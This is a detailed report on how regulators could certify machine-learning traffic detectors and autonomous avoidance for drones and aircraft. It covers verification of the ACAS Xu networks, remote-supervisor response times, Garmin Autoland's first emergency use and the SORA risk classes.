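DO-178C, the standard for conventional aviation software, relies on tracing code to requirements. Engineers break each requirement for the aircraft into smaller ones until programmers can write code for them, so a reviewer can find the reason for any line. Testers also measure how much of the code their tests have run, because untested code may contain faults.

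The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* explains that a trained network may have thousands of weights that do basic arithmetic, and that nobody can trace them to a requirement such as "detect gliders". High test coverage also doesn't show that the network has been tested thoroughly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

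The FAA's roadmap, from July 2024, separates networks that stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and leaves the latter to research.

### What evidence could take its place?

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Applicants must show that they have found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the network performs well enough on new data.

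The first step is to define the operating domain, which for a traffic detector would include the visibility, light, backgrounds and types of aircraft it must handle. Four levels of visibility, three kinds of light, three backgrounds and six types of aircraft would make 216 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of aircraft, testers need about 300 independent encounters without a miss. Testing every combination this way would take about 65,000 encounters.

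Amazon's dataset is much too small for that. About a fifth of its labelled aircraft are below the horizon. If background and visibility were unrelated, only about 50 sequences would show an aircraft against the ground in poor visibility, and the tenth of the dataset that Ghosh and colleagues set aside for checking would contain about five of them. An applicant could exclude poor visibility from the domain, provided the drone can recognise and avoid it, but could not exclude gliders from airspace where they fly.

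The data must also be accurate, correctly labelled and representative of the domain, and engineers must test the network on data they did not use to train it. Amazon's dataset came without an official test set, according to *TransVisDrone*, so researchers divide it in different ways and their scores are hard to compare.

EASA also wants a numerical bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network could do on new data than in the test. A standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a simple one:

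gap ≤ √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of independent test encounters and δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 encounters and δ at 5%, the true miss rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. Reducing the gap to 0.1 points would take 1.5 million encounters. The bound also assumes that encounters in service resemble those in the test, so it no longer applies if the drone moves to a valley where people fly gliders.

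Run-time checks can warn of images unlike the training data, such as the blurred ones discussed earlier, but safety also depends on how the aircraft responds to the warning. ViSafe's developers plan to make their safety controller ignore unfamiliar inputs, because false detections can disrupt it. That is reasonable for a smear on the lens, but the controller might also ignore an aircraft with an unfamiliar shape. Treating the warning as a loss of awareness would be safer, though it would interrupt more flights.

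A second sensor that works differently, such as radar, probably helps most, provided the two sensors do not miss the same aircraft. If gliders make up 2% of the traffic and both sensors miss all of them, the pair misses at least one aircraft in 50, however well each detects the rest. The applicant has to test the pair together on the aircraft that are hardest for both to detect.

### Where the rules stand

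Aviation software has five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept machine learning only below level B, and only if developers train the network on labelled examples before it enters service. A network does not qualify for a lower level just because it is part of a larger system.

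EASA is writing general rules before it approves many products. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which would apply the European Union's AI Act to aviation. This proposal was the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) did not include the second stage in the recent work it listed for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

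The same conference paper sorts AI into levels by the human's role. An aircraft that avoids traffic without a pilot would come under level 3, where people intervene little or not at all during the operation. EASA had no guidance for that level until June 2026, when it released a draft that also covers flights with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed on 12 August.

The FAA instead works through individual projects, starting with low-risk ones. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, agreed with the FAA on how to certify a small level D neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. A pilot decides whether to take the advice. The roadmap estimated that regulators might agree on methods for the more critical systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. It also set early 2026 as the target for position papers on particular uses. On 28 September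 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

A joint standard is meant to bring the two approaches together. The European body EUROCAE calls it ED-324, and the US-based SAE International calls it ARP6983. In August 2025 SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in mid-2027. The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

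Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is also concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little about evaluating the finished one. This criticism is fair for a traffic detector, because a team could document its data and training perfectly and still produce a detector that misses gliders. Only a test with gliders would reveal the problem.

### The ACAS Xu networks

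ACAS Xu shows how much engineers can prove about a neural network when it has a narrow task. Its table of scores for choosing turns took up about two gigabytes. To save memory, researchers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table, which together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes as input the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs scores for five pieces of advice, which *MUC-G4* (2025) lists: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second.

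An approximation can be wrong in places that nobody has tested. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University introduced Reluplex, a program that checks whether any input in a region could make a network break a rule. Each neuron is off, outputting zero, if its input is negative. Otherwise it is on and passes the input through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula and easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex considers both states of a neuron only when it has to, so it rules out most patterns without examining them.

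It proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. It also found an input that broke another rule, and the researchers planned to correct the fault by retraining.

Checking has since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) sets 186 problems based on the original ten rules. When first attempted, some of these took days and some never finished. Programs now get 116 seconds for each. In results from *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the fastest programs settled many of them in about a second, proving some rules and finding counterexamples to others.

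The method in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability of an unsafe output, which is more informative than showing that one exists. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) distinguishes checking a network alone from checking it together with the vehicle it steers. The combined check is often harder, but it matters because a single good output does not guarantee a safe flight.

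These proofs, like those about NASA's DAIDALUS, do not show that the aircraft has detected anything. The network gets its inputs from a tracker, so it gives no advice about a glider that the sensors have missed. If the tracker reports the glider on the wrong side of the aircraft, the network may advise a turn towards it even though the proof is correct.

Engineers also cannot easily write the same kind of proof for a detector. "Close and approaching from the left" describes a simple region of possible values for five numbers, but an AirTrack image has five million pixels, and no formula describes all the images that contain a glider. Engineers can also compare the ACAS Xu networks with a table, and Collins's network with the calculation it replaces. For a new image of the sky, the right answer has to come from a person or from another aircraft's recorded position. Success with the ACAS Xu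 and Collins networks is therefore weak evidence that regulators could certify a detector in the same way.

### Can testing reach aviation's failure rates?

Testers would have to fly a large aircraft for more than 340,000 years without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that it meets the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Amazon's dataset contains 164 hours. Developers of conventional software avoid such long tests by relying on tracing and coverage, which do not work for a network. Alves and colleagues add that current assurance relies on handing control to a human when automation cannot cope, which is impossible on an aircraft without a pilot. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on US research that ended in 2024, concludes that certification still needs significant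 advances before such systems can use machine learning safely.

The FAA is more optimistic about extending existing methods and expects its present rules to be adequate for fixed networks. Those rules require equipment to do its job and any failures to have acceptable effects. The FAA also suggests that level D may be enough for small drones, even where a fault could cause loss of control. A small drone's detector might then fall within the first edition of ED-324.

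The detector does not have to reach one in a billion by itself, because dangerous encounters are rare. If a drone with no avoidance system had a near mid-air collision with a non-broadcasting aircraft once every 100,000 flight hours, and one in ten of these were an actual collision, there would be one collision per million hours. To reduce that to one per billion, avoidance would have to fail in fewer than one encounter in 1,000. Showing this would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure, which is a large but feasible test programme.

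Present detectors are far from meeting the failure rates expected of large aircraft. AirTrack fell short in one encounter in 28, not counting late or mistaken manoeuvres. ASTM's limit for small drones is much easier to meet, since it allows a risk ratio of 0.30 in encounters with aircraft that do not broadcast. Statistical testing can show whether a detector meets that limit, as long as the test includes hard cases in realistic proportions, but it cannot yet show that one meets the rates for large aircraft.

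More flying will not automatically close the gap. The FAA wants developers to use in-service data to find weaknesses, but each retrained network needs assurance again. And if a drone passes a glider without detecting it, the drone's own data will not show the miss. To find it, the operator would need an independent record of the traffic, such as ground radar tracks.

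## Can a remote supervisor make up for what the aircraft misses?

A remote supervisor can steer the aircraft away from traffic it has missed only if another source reveals that traffic in time. In a NASA flight test, remote pilots took 8 to 13 seconds on average to respond to an alert about non-cooperative traffic. That is fast enough if a radar detects the other aircraft 2.5 nautical miles away, but too slow for many small drones that rely on cameras. Software therefore has to make the most urgent decisions even when a pilot is watching. A supervisor is more likely to help with less urgent decisions, such as keeping drones out of an area where gliders are flying.

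### Who has to act?

"Supervision" covers several arrangements, which differ most in what happens if the supervisor does nothing. Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues define five levels of automation in *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*. The table applies these levels to avoiding traffic.

| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | If the aircraft's sensors miss a glider |
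|---|---|---|
| Human control: the person does everything | The aircraft holds its course | The person can order a manoeuvre after learning of the glider another way |
| Shared control: the software proposes, the person approves | The aircraft holds its course | The same |
| Supervisory control: the software acts and informs the person, who can intervene | The aircraft manoeuvres | The same |
| Automated control: the software involves the person only if it detects a problem | The aircraft manoeuvres | The software detects no problem, so nobody acts |
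| Full automation: no person takes part | The aircraft manoeuvres | Nobody acts |

If the supervisor doesn't respond in time, an aircraft that needs approval does nothing, while one subject only to a veto carries out its chosen manoeuvre. Suppose the software picks a good manoeuvre in 98 of 100 encounters, and the supervisor responds in time in 90. If the aircraft needs approval, it will do nothing in 10 encounters. If the supervisor only has a veto, at most two bad manoeuvres go ahead, plus any harm from vetoing good ones. A veto is therefore safer when the software is reliable and time is short, but neither arrangement helps if the software and the supervisor have both missed the glider.

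Responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart can also shift during an encounter. Sakakeeny and colleagues suggest that a controller could separate the aircraft while they are far apart, the remote pilot could take over as they get closer, and the unmanned aircraft would act alone once the pilot had no time to react. They leave open when relying on the pilot stops being safe.

### How long a remote decision takes

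Traffic information must first travel from the aircraft to the pilot's display. The pilot then notices the alert, works out what it means, chooses a heading and enters it, sometimes after calling a controller. The command travels back, and the aircraft starts to turn. NASA's response times run from the alert to the moment the pilot sends the command, so they leave out most of the link delay and the turn itself.

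In *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6* (Vincent, Rorie and colleagues, 2021), seven experienced drone pilots controlled a real unmanned aircraft flying at about 60 knots while a crewed aeroplane flew towards it. NASA's DAIDALUS software gave two kinds of alert. A corrective alert, given up to 60 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, normally leaves time to call a controller. A warning alert, given at 30 seconds or less, requires immediate action. For non-cooperative traffic, pilots took an average of 13.25 seconds to respond when the first alert was corrective and 8 seconds when it was a warning.

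The table subtracts these averages from the time available in each type of encounter.

| Encounter | Time from first alert to loss of well clear | Average response | Left for link delay and turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow aircraft, crossing | 52 s | 13 s | 39 s |
| Slow aircraft, head-on | 40 s | 13 s | 27 s |
| Fast aircraft, crossing | 38 s | 13 s | 25 s |
| Fast aircraft, head-on | 29 s | 8 s | 21 s |

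This was enough time, and no pilot lost well clear. The closest approach was 2,872 feet, compared with a horizontal limit of 2,200 feet. But 74% of the encounters had reached the warning level by the time the pilot sent a manoeuvre.

Pilots had responded faster in an earlier simulation, taking 9.4 seconds after corrective alerts and 7.1 after warnings. Vincent and colleagues suggest that pilots may have tried harder to get a controller's agreement because the aircraft was real. Simulations may therefore underestimate how long a remote decision takes in service.

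The sensor's range matters more than a second or two of response time. In another simulation described by Vincent and colleagues, losses of well clear and near mid-air collisions rose dramatically when the range was 2.0 or 1.5 nautical miles instead of 2.5 or 3.0. Small drones that rely on cameras often have a much shorter detection range. Two aircraft closing at 200 knots cover AirTrack's reliable range of about 700 metres in 6.8 seconds, so they could collide before an average pilot had responded even to a warning.

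The flight test did not examine whether pilots can make up for poor sensors. The drone's radar had too little range, so the team used accurate ADS-B positions instead and hid them until the other aircraft came within 2.5 nautical miles and 110 degrees of the drone's nose. The pilots never faced a false position, or an aircraft within those limits that the sensor had missed.

The pilots sometimes lost track of traffic because of their own manoeuvres. They turned by an average of 128 degrees, and in 41% of the non-cooperative encounters the other aircraft left the sensor's field of view before the two aircraft were clear of each other. The pilot then has to decide when to turn back without seeing where the traffic is.

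### One person and several aircraft

In *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues had military drone pilots control one, three and five simulated aircraft. Each 40-minute session included six planned conflicts with other traffic. When only one aircraft was in conflict, the number under control made no significant difference to response times. When two were in conflict at once, pilots usually dealt first with the one they were already looking at and took about 30 seconds to respond to the other conflict. Some did not notice the second conflict until it became a warning.

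In the fast head-on encounters of the flight test, a response that took 30 seconds would have come just too late to keep the aircraft well clear. The comparison is rough because Monk's simultaneous conflicts began with corrective alerts, and pilots respond faster to warnings.

Pilots lost well clear in none of 86 conflicts with one aircraft, one of 90 with three and two of 89 with five. These numbers are too small to establish a trend. Only one loss was due to a late response. In the other two, pilots returned to course too soon.

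Performance fell much more on tasks without an alert. Pilots were supposed to move each aircraft on after it had circled a target for a set time. On average, they were 16 seconds late with one aircraft and 214 seconds late with five. This is a bad sign for detecting missed traffic, because an aircraft that the sensors miss does not set off an alert either, so the supervisor would have to notice it without a prompt.

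The most favourable results come from *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), a study done with the drone delivery company Wing. It tested pilots who supervised either 25–30 or 80–100 simulated drones in flight. The drones flew largely by themselves, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft on an ADS-B display and could pause operations. The pilots' workload generally stayed in the normal range, and their awareness was good to very good. The researchers concluded that they had debunked the theory that pilots perform worse when they supervise more drones.

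That conclusion is too strong. Only six pilots contributed data to the busiest condition, so the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that there were none. They always flew that condition second, after an hour's practice with fewer drones. The researchers also designed the encounters so that pilots would not need to pause operations. An ADS-B display shows only aircraft that broadcast, so the pilots never had to find a glider without a transponder. The study does show that one person can comfortably watch many reliable drones when there is little to do.

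Other studies found lower limits. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested six professional pilots with a three-dimensional display of up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots kept good awareness of five to ten drones, but with more, they mostly reacted to problems as they appeared. According to Aerospace America, operators told researchers at NASA's Langley centre that they could handle only one problem at a time, so they would need more automation for routine work. The researchers thought going from four aircraft to ten would fundamentally change the task. *GURU* (2026) cites military field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

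These results are compatible if the number of problems matters more than the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs a minute of attention at random times, on average once every ten hours. While a supervisor of ten drones deals with one problem, there is a 1.5% chance that another drone will need attention. With 100 drones, the chance is 15%. But problems do not always arise at random. Fog or a failed antenna could affect all 100 drones at once, and a light aircraft could fly through several drones' routes.

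Dealing with one problem also weakens a supervisor's awareness of the rest. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *Interruptions in Multi-Vehicle Supervision (DRACO)*, explain that people's memory of the main task fades during an interruption and they may not notice what has changed when they return. In one experiment they cite, interruptions significantly reduced students' understanding of what was happening in videos, but not their perception of individual details. Similarly, a supervisor might see every aircraft on the display and still not realise that two are about to conflict.

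Better displays can help to some extent. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), cues that people could feel improved their awareness of hazards without increasing their workload. However, the experiment relied on people's ratings of their own awareness, which are unreliable.

The number of drones that one person supervises varies widely among commercial operators. At a July 2025 meeting of regulators, companies and researchers, a Eurocontrol representative said that one person typically supervised four drones in European delivery and inspection flights, and that some operators had reached ten beyond visual line of sight (m:N Working Group, *Meeting Summary*, 2025). In New Zealand the maximum was three for drones that spray crops. Chancey and Politowicz list 24 for Zipline, a delivery company.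 These ratios are of little use for judging safety unless we also know how often the drones need help and whether the supervisor has to look for traffic.

### When the link fails

If the link fails, neither the remote pilot nor a controller can order a manoeuvre. Sakakeeny and colleagues call the aircraft autonomous in this state, which is close to how ICAO uses the word. Someone has delegated the decision before take-off, either to software that avoids traffic or to a fixed plan that does not account for it.

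People on the ground can still help a little. A controller can move other aircraft out of the way, and the remote pilot can tell the controller where the drone is likely to go. Neither step protects a glider whose pilot is not talking to anyone. If several drones lose their links at the same time, they also have to avoid one another.

A rare loss of link adds little to the average risk. Suppose the pilot and software together achieve a risk ratio of 0.10, and the aircraft does nothing about traffic when the link is down. If the link is down in 1% of encounters, the combined ratio is:

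0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.109

If the link is down in 10% of encounters, the ratio is 0.19, above the 0.18 that ASTM allowed for traffic that broadcasts its position. The ratio depends on how often the link fails during encounters, which may be more often than the average over a whole flight. For example, a drone flying low behind a hill can lose its radio link where it might also meet a helicopter.

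Short interruptions of the link also matter. If the software must wait until the link has been down for 15 seconds before avoiding traffic by itself, it could lose about half of the 29 seconds available in a fast head-on encounter. It would be safer to let the software act whenever time is running out, whether or not the link works.

Approval to fly home after a lost link does not show that an aircraft is ready to fly without a supervisor. If the link is down in 1% of encounters with other traffic, the software acts alone only in that 1%. A regulator could reasonably accept a higher failure rate in those encounters than it would for an aircraft that always acts alone.

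### Does the supervisor add judgement or only accountability?

The case for relying on a supervisor's judgement is strongest when there are minutes to decide. A supervisor who hears about a gliding competition can close a route before any drone meets a glider. Wing's pilots were expected to pause operations in bad weather, which also does not require reacting within seconds. Supervisors can use information that the aircraft does not receive, which can compensate for sensors that detect gliders poorly.

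In the last seconds of an encounter, the supervisor may be able to do little to prevent a collision, yet still be blamed for it. At the 2025 meeting, regulators discussed the "moral crumple zone", the position of a person who takes the blame for a system he or she could hardly control. The law already makes the pilot in command responsible, but that responsibility does not make a collision any less likely if the display does not show the glider, or shows it with five seconds left.

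The regulators also noted that a person who may have to take over needs regular tasks to stay aware of the situation. Highly reliable drones make this difficult because they leave the supervisor little to do. Adding a second person does not always help. The Eurocontrol representative described operations in which doing so had caused confusion because the roles were unclear.

An experiment could measure what the supervisor adds. Researchers would run the same simulated encounters with and without a supervisor, hiding some aircraft from the drone's sensors but leaving them on a ground radar or mentioning them in a radio call. Suppose the software alone has 50 near mid-air collisions in 1,000 encounters. If the supervisor prevents 10 and causes 4 by vetoing good manoeuvres, 44 remain, a reduction of 12%. If the supervisor causes as many as they prevent, supervision adds accountability but no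 protection from traffic. Operators could make a similar estimate from real flights by recording every intervention and simulating what would have happened without it.

None of the experiments described here made this comparison. In 2026 NASA and Wisk, a company developing autonomous air taxis, simulated one supervisor overseeing three autonomous aircraft. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* reports that they measured communication response times, task delays, awareness and workload, but gives no results. Good scores on these measures would show that the supervisor was able to help, but not that the aircraft were safer as a result.

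## What have regulators permitted so far?

Regulators have let software steer small delivery drones away from traffic and land a light aircraft when its pilot cannot. Each permission limits where or when the software may act, and a person or company remains responsible for the flight. Several permissions rely more on the aircraft being likely to meet little traffic than on its ability to detect traffic.

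### A ban on flights that nobody could override

The FAA's *Integration of Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in the National Airspace System* (2013) included "Autonomous operations are not permitted" among its planning assumptions. Under the other assumptions, each pilot in command would control only one aircraft and could take over at any time in normal operation, and every aircraft would fly on an instrument flight plan and broadcast its position. The assumptions did not apply to small drones that stayed within sight of their crew.

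The FAA defined an autonomous operation as one in which the design prevents anyone from affecting the aircraft's normal operation. Under this definition, as under ICAO's, software could choose an avoidance manoeuvre without breaking the ban on autonomous operations, as long as a pilot could overrule it.

The FAA had set similar limits in a 2012 concept, under which unmanned flights would resemble ordinary instrument flights as closely as possible. Brooker (2013), in *Introducing Unmanned Aircraft Systems into a High Reliability ATC System*, helps to explain the caution. An authority can err by holding back a technology that would have improved safety or by introducing one that is not ready. Until 1993, mid-air collisions that killed ten or more people in a civil aircraft were typically less than a year apart, but there were only four in the next two decades. Brooker expects decision-makers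 with such a good record to worry more about introducing a technology too early than about holding one back.

That preference is easier to defend for unmanned aircraft than it was for TCAS. Each year of delay left airliners exposed to collisions that TCAS could have prevented. Refusing a drone flight has drawbacks too, but it does not make existing traffic less safe.

### Cherry Point

A squadron at Marine Corps Air Station Cherry Point in North Carolina needed to fly its Shadow drones about six nautical miles through ordinary airspace to reach a restricted area. The Marines posted a pair of observers on the ground every nautical mile, so one crossing typically took 12 people. *Unmanned Aircraft System Airspace Integration in the National Airspace* (Spriesterbach, Bruns and colleagues, 2013) describes the radar system that replaced the observers.

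The Army had already flown with a simpler system at El Mirage, California, in April 2011. A green light meant the drone could fly near the airfield, and a red one meant it had to land as soon as possible. The software treated any aircraft the radar detected as a worst case, at the drone's height and heading straight for it at 250 knots.

The Cherry Point system used the station's existing radar, which covered 40 nautical miles, and took account of how fast each aircraft was flying. It had three lights:

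| Light | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | No monitored aircraft could reach the drone's corridor in time, even by accelerating to 250 knots |
| Yellow | At least one could reach it by accelerating |
| Red | At least one could reach it at its present speed, or important equipment had failed |

A Shadow flying at 90 knots covers six nautical miles in four minutes. The designers increased this to 5.2 minutes to allow for wind and the climb. A light aircraft flying at 120 knots covers 10.4 nautical miles in that time, so the light would be red if the aircraft was within 10.4 nautical miles of the corridor. If the aircraft accelerated by two knots per second, the rate the designers assumed, it could cover about 20.5 nautical miles, so the light would be yellow if it was between 10.4 and 20.5 nautical miles away.

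The drone could enter the corridor only when the light was green. Once inside, it had to keep going even if the light changed, because it should still have had time to get across.

The system did not score aircraft using individual transponder codes, because the designers assumed that a controller was keeping them away from others. It monitored the rest, including light aircraft on the general code for visual flight, which this report would otherwise count as cooperative. It also monitored gliders without transponders if the radar detected them.

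The FAA reviewed the software, engineering design and crew procedures before authorising the flights in June 2013. It also required a comparison showing that the system was at least as safe as earlier flights with human observers. This is a much easier test than proving a given collision rate, but it provides little evidence of absolute safety if the observers often missed traffic.

At Cherry Point, a dedicated operator read the light to the drone's commander, who had sole authority over whether to cross. The software made no decision. The drone waited until the airspace was clear, so it never had to manoeuvre around other aircraft. NASA's safety case for its Arctic flights that year relied on much the same idea.

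Other operators have since used ground radar instead of a chase aircraft. In August 2019 the FAA authorised the manufacturer General Atomics to fly a large Predator B within 60 nautical miles of its base in North Dakota, according to *GA-ASI to Conduct Unmanned Flights with Ground-Based Sense and Avoid* (Ball, 2019). General acceptance has taken longer. The Navy certified a system called Guardian in 2023, but in September 2024 the FAA was still evaluating it as another way to comply with see and avoid, according to the US military's media service, DVIDS (2024).

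### Delivery drones

A drone making a short crossing can wait for an empty sky, but delivery drones have to share the air with other aircraft. The FAA has therefore let some delivery companies replace observers with equipment that detects traffic in flight. In September 2023 it allowed Zipline to rely on position broadcasts and onboard microphones. In May 2024 it allowed Amazon's Prime Air to fly beyond visual line of sight with its onboard detect-and-avoid system. Amazon had flown the drone near aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon while FAA inspectors watched.

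These drones choose and fly their own avoiding manoeuvres, so in practice the companies have handed them one of the reserved decisions. A demonstration like Amazon's shows that the system can cope with several kinds of aircraft, but involves far too few encounters to establish a risk ratio.

A pilot remains legally in command of such flights, and of those that smaller operators make under FAA waivers. For example, the FAA (2025) allowed an operator to fly a small drone out of the pilot's sight and up to 1,000 feet, instead of the usual 400. The waiver removed the duty to watch the drone but kept the remote pilot in command, and the FAA could cancel it if the operator broke any of its conditions. Part 108, the planned US rule for routine flights beyond visual line of sight, is meant to replace many of these individual permissions.

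### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland has much wider authority than a delivery drone's avoidance software. If the pilot can't fly, it chooses an airport, flies there and lands. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the FAA first certified it in May 2020 and that more than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026. *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval* (Ryan, 2026) reports that US and European authorities approved it for the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September.

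Anyone on board can start the system by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot has not touched the controls for some time or the cabin loses pressure. According to EASA's *Emergency Autoland*, it then compares airports by runway length and width, distance, fuel, terrain and weather, and keeps checking for known terrain and weather hazards until the aircraft lands. It considers only runways with a satellite-based approach that gives lateral and vertical guidance, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*.

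Autoland warns other aircraft, which have to keep clear. It announces the emergency on a frequency that many pilots monitor. Within 12 miles of the airport, it also broadcasts on the frequency that the controller or local pilots use, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*. After landing, it repeats every 90 seconds that a disabled aircraft is on the runway. It avoids the busiest class of US airport and prohibited areas, but it will fly through other airspace without a clearance.

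The law supports this arrangement by giving an aircraft in distress priority over all others. A drone delivering a parcel has no such priority, and its operator cannot expect controllers to clear other aircraft out of its way several times an hour.

The FAA's lead official for pilotless aircraft technology said in 2020 that the key to certifying Autoland was to "bound where it can be used and how it can be used", Aviation Today reported. The official called emergency use a first step that would provide experience before anyone used such technology more regularly.

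Restricting the system to emergencies lowers the reliability it needs. With nobody else able to fly, the alternative to Autoland is probably a crash, so even an imperfect system saves lives. It is also rarely used. If pilots became incapacitated once in a million flight hours and the system then failed once in 100 landings, there would be one accident every 100 million hours. If a drone met a dangerous encounter once every 1,000 hours and its software also failed once in 100, there would be one every 100,000 hours.

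### One landing in Colorado

By October 2026 Autoland had one recorded activation outside tests and demonstrations. On 20 December 2025 a King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet while climbing out of Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the plane there, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). Garmin said this was the system's first emergency use (Sweeney and Ali, ABC News, 2025, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*).

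Neither pilot was incapacitated. They left the system on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operating company said that the pilots had used their emergency authority under section 91.3 to leave it on, and that they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. That section lets pilots depart from the rules in an emergency, a power that is hard to transfer to software.

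Meanwhile, the aircraft kept broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. It had correctly detected the loss of pressure but wrongly classified the people on board as incapacitated. In Endsley's terms, this was a harmless failure of comprehension. A controller cleared the King Air to land on any runway, told another pilot to make a full stop and had others wait while the airport was closed.

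The company that had installed the system called this level of autonomy "operational and proven". One successful landing is weak evidence for that, because at 95% confidence it is consistent with a failure rate as high as 95%. Trust in Autoland therefore has to come mainly from the testing before certification. The landing also provides almost no evidence about avoiding traffic, because people on the ground and in other cockpits handled that.

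In 2021 Garmin's head of aviation, Phil Straub, said an aircraft could already technically fly a whole trip by itself, from taxiing out to landing, but that the national airspace lacked the infrastructure to support it (NBAA, 2021).

### Automating tasks instead of aircraft

The FAA now prefers to ask which task is automated and avoids approving something as broad as an "autonomous aircraft". The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automated tasks into four categories:

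| Category | Can the automation do the task? | Must the pilot monitor it? | Can the pilot do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No, it only helps | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

By these definitions, the lights at Cherry Point were assistive. Autoland is close to alternative automation, since it works without supervision but a capable pilot can take over. One aircraft can have tasks in several categories. For example, a drone might avoid traffic autonomously while a person chooses its route and decides whether the weather is good enough to fly.

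The FAA's position has changed since 2013. It now accepts that some unmanned operations depend on certain tasks becoming autonomous, and it lets applicants propose which ones. It also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, so a small drone over farmland should need less than an airliner. The FAA advises against calling automation an "assistant" or a team member because people may then misjudge what it can do.

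The framework does not itself approve anything. In its last category, autonomous automation must reliably choose appropriate behaviour in all possible operating conditions, because nobody can step in. Yet the FAA observes that aircraft sometimes meet conditions that neither the designer nor the operator foresaw, and that pilots have traditionally dealt with them. For traffic, the standard of "all possible operating conditions" would cover the glider against a dark hillside. The FAA names see and avoid as a human task for which somebody still has to define the requirements.

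An applicant can make the condition much easier to meet by narrowing the task from avoiding all traffic, which is almost impossible to demonstrate, to avoiding only aircraft that fly below 400 feet in a specific area and broadcast their position. Something else then has to protect the aircraft that do not broadcast.

### Europe's categories and the SORA method

ICAO's new operating standards for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft are due to apply from 26 November 2026. They are still written for aircraft with a licensed pilot on the ground.

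The European Union sorts drone flights into three categories by risk. Flights in the open category need no authorisation, but the drone must stay low and normally within sight. The specific category covers riskier flights, such as most flights beyond visual line of sight, and the operator usually needs an authorisation. The certified category is for the highest risks, such as carrying passengers, and is regulated much like ordinary aviation. EU law defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. It does not allow such operations in the open category, so an operator would have to apply under one of the other two.

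Most operators in the specific category use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. Operators first assign the flight an air-risk class based on how likely it is to meet crewed aircraft. They may argue for a lower class, for example because they will fly only at night, when local traffic is light. The final class determines how well the drone must avoid the remaining traffic.

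| Air-risk class | Typical airspace | Required avoidance | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Closed to other traffic, or where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly | None | None set |
| b | Uncontrolled, below 500 feet, over countryside | Low | 0.66 |
| c | Uncontrolled, below 500 feet, over a town | Medium | 0.33 |
| d | Controlled, above 500 feet, or near a major airport | High | 0.10 |

For low performance, the operator should be able to detect about half of the aircraft that come close enough to matter. For medium performance, the figure is about 90%. A drone cannot avoid an aircraft that it has not detected, so these figures determine how well the manoeuvres have to work:

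- class b: (1 − 0.66) / 0.50 = 68% of detected aircraft
- class c: (1 − 0.33) / 0.90 = 74% of detected aircraft

Two of ASSURE's simulated Cessna pilots looking out for each other (0.584) would meet the class b target but not the class c target. The ViSafe camera system would meet the strictest target when the other aircraft is seen against the sky (0.10), but would fail the easiest when it is seen against the ground (0.91).

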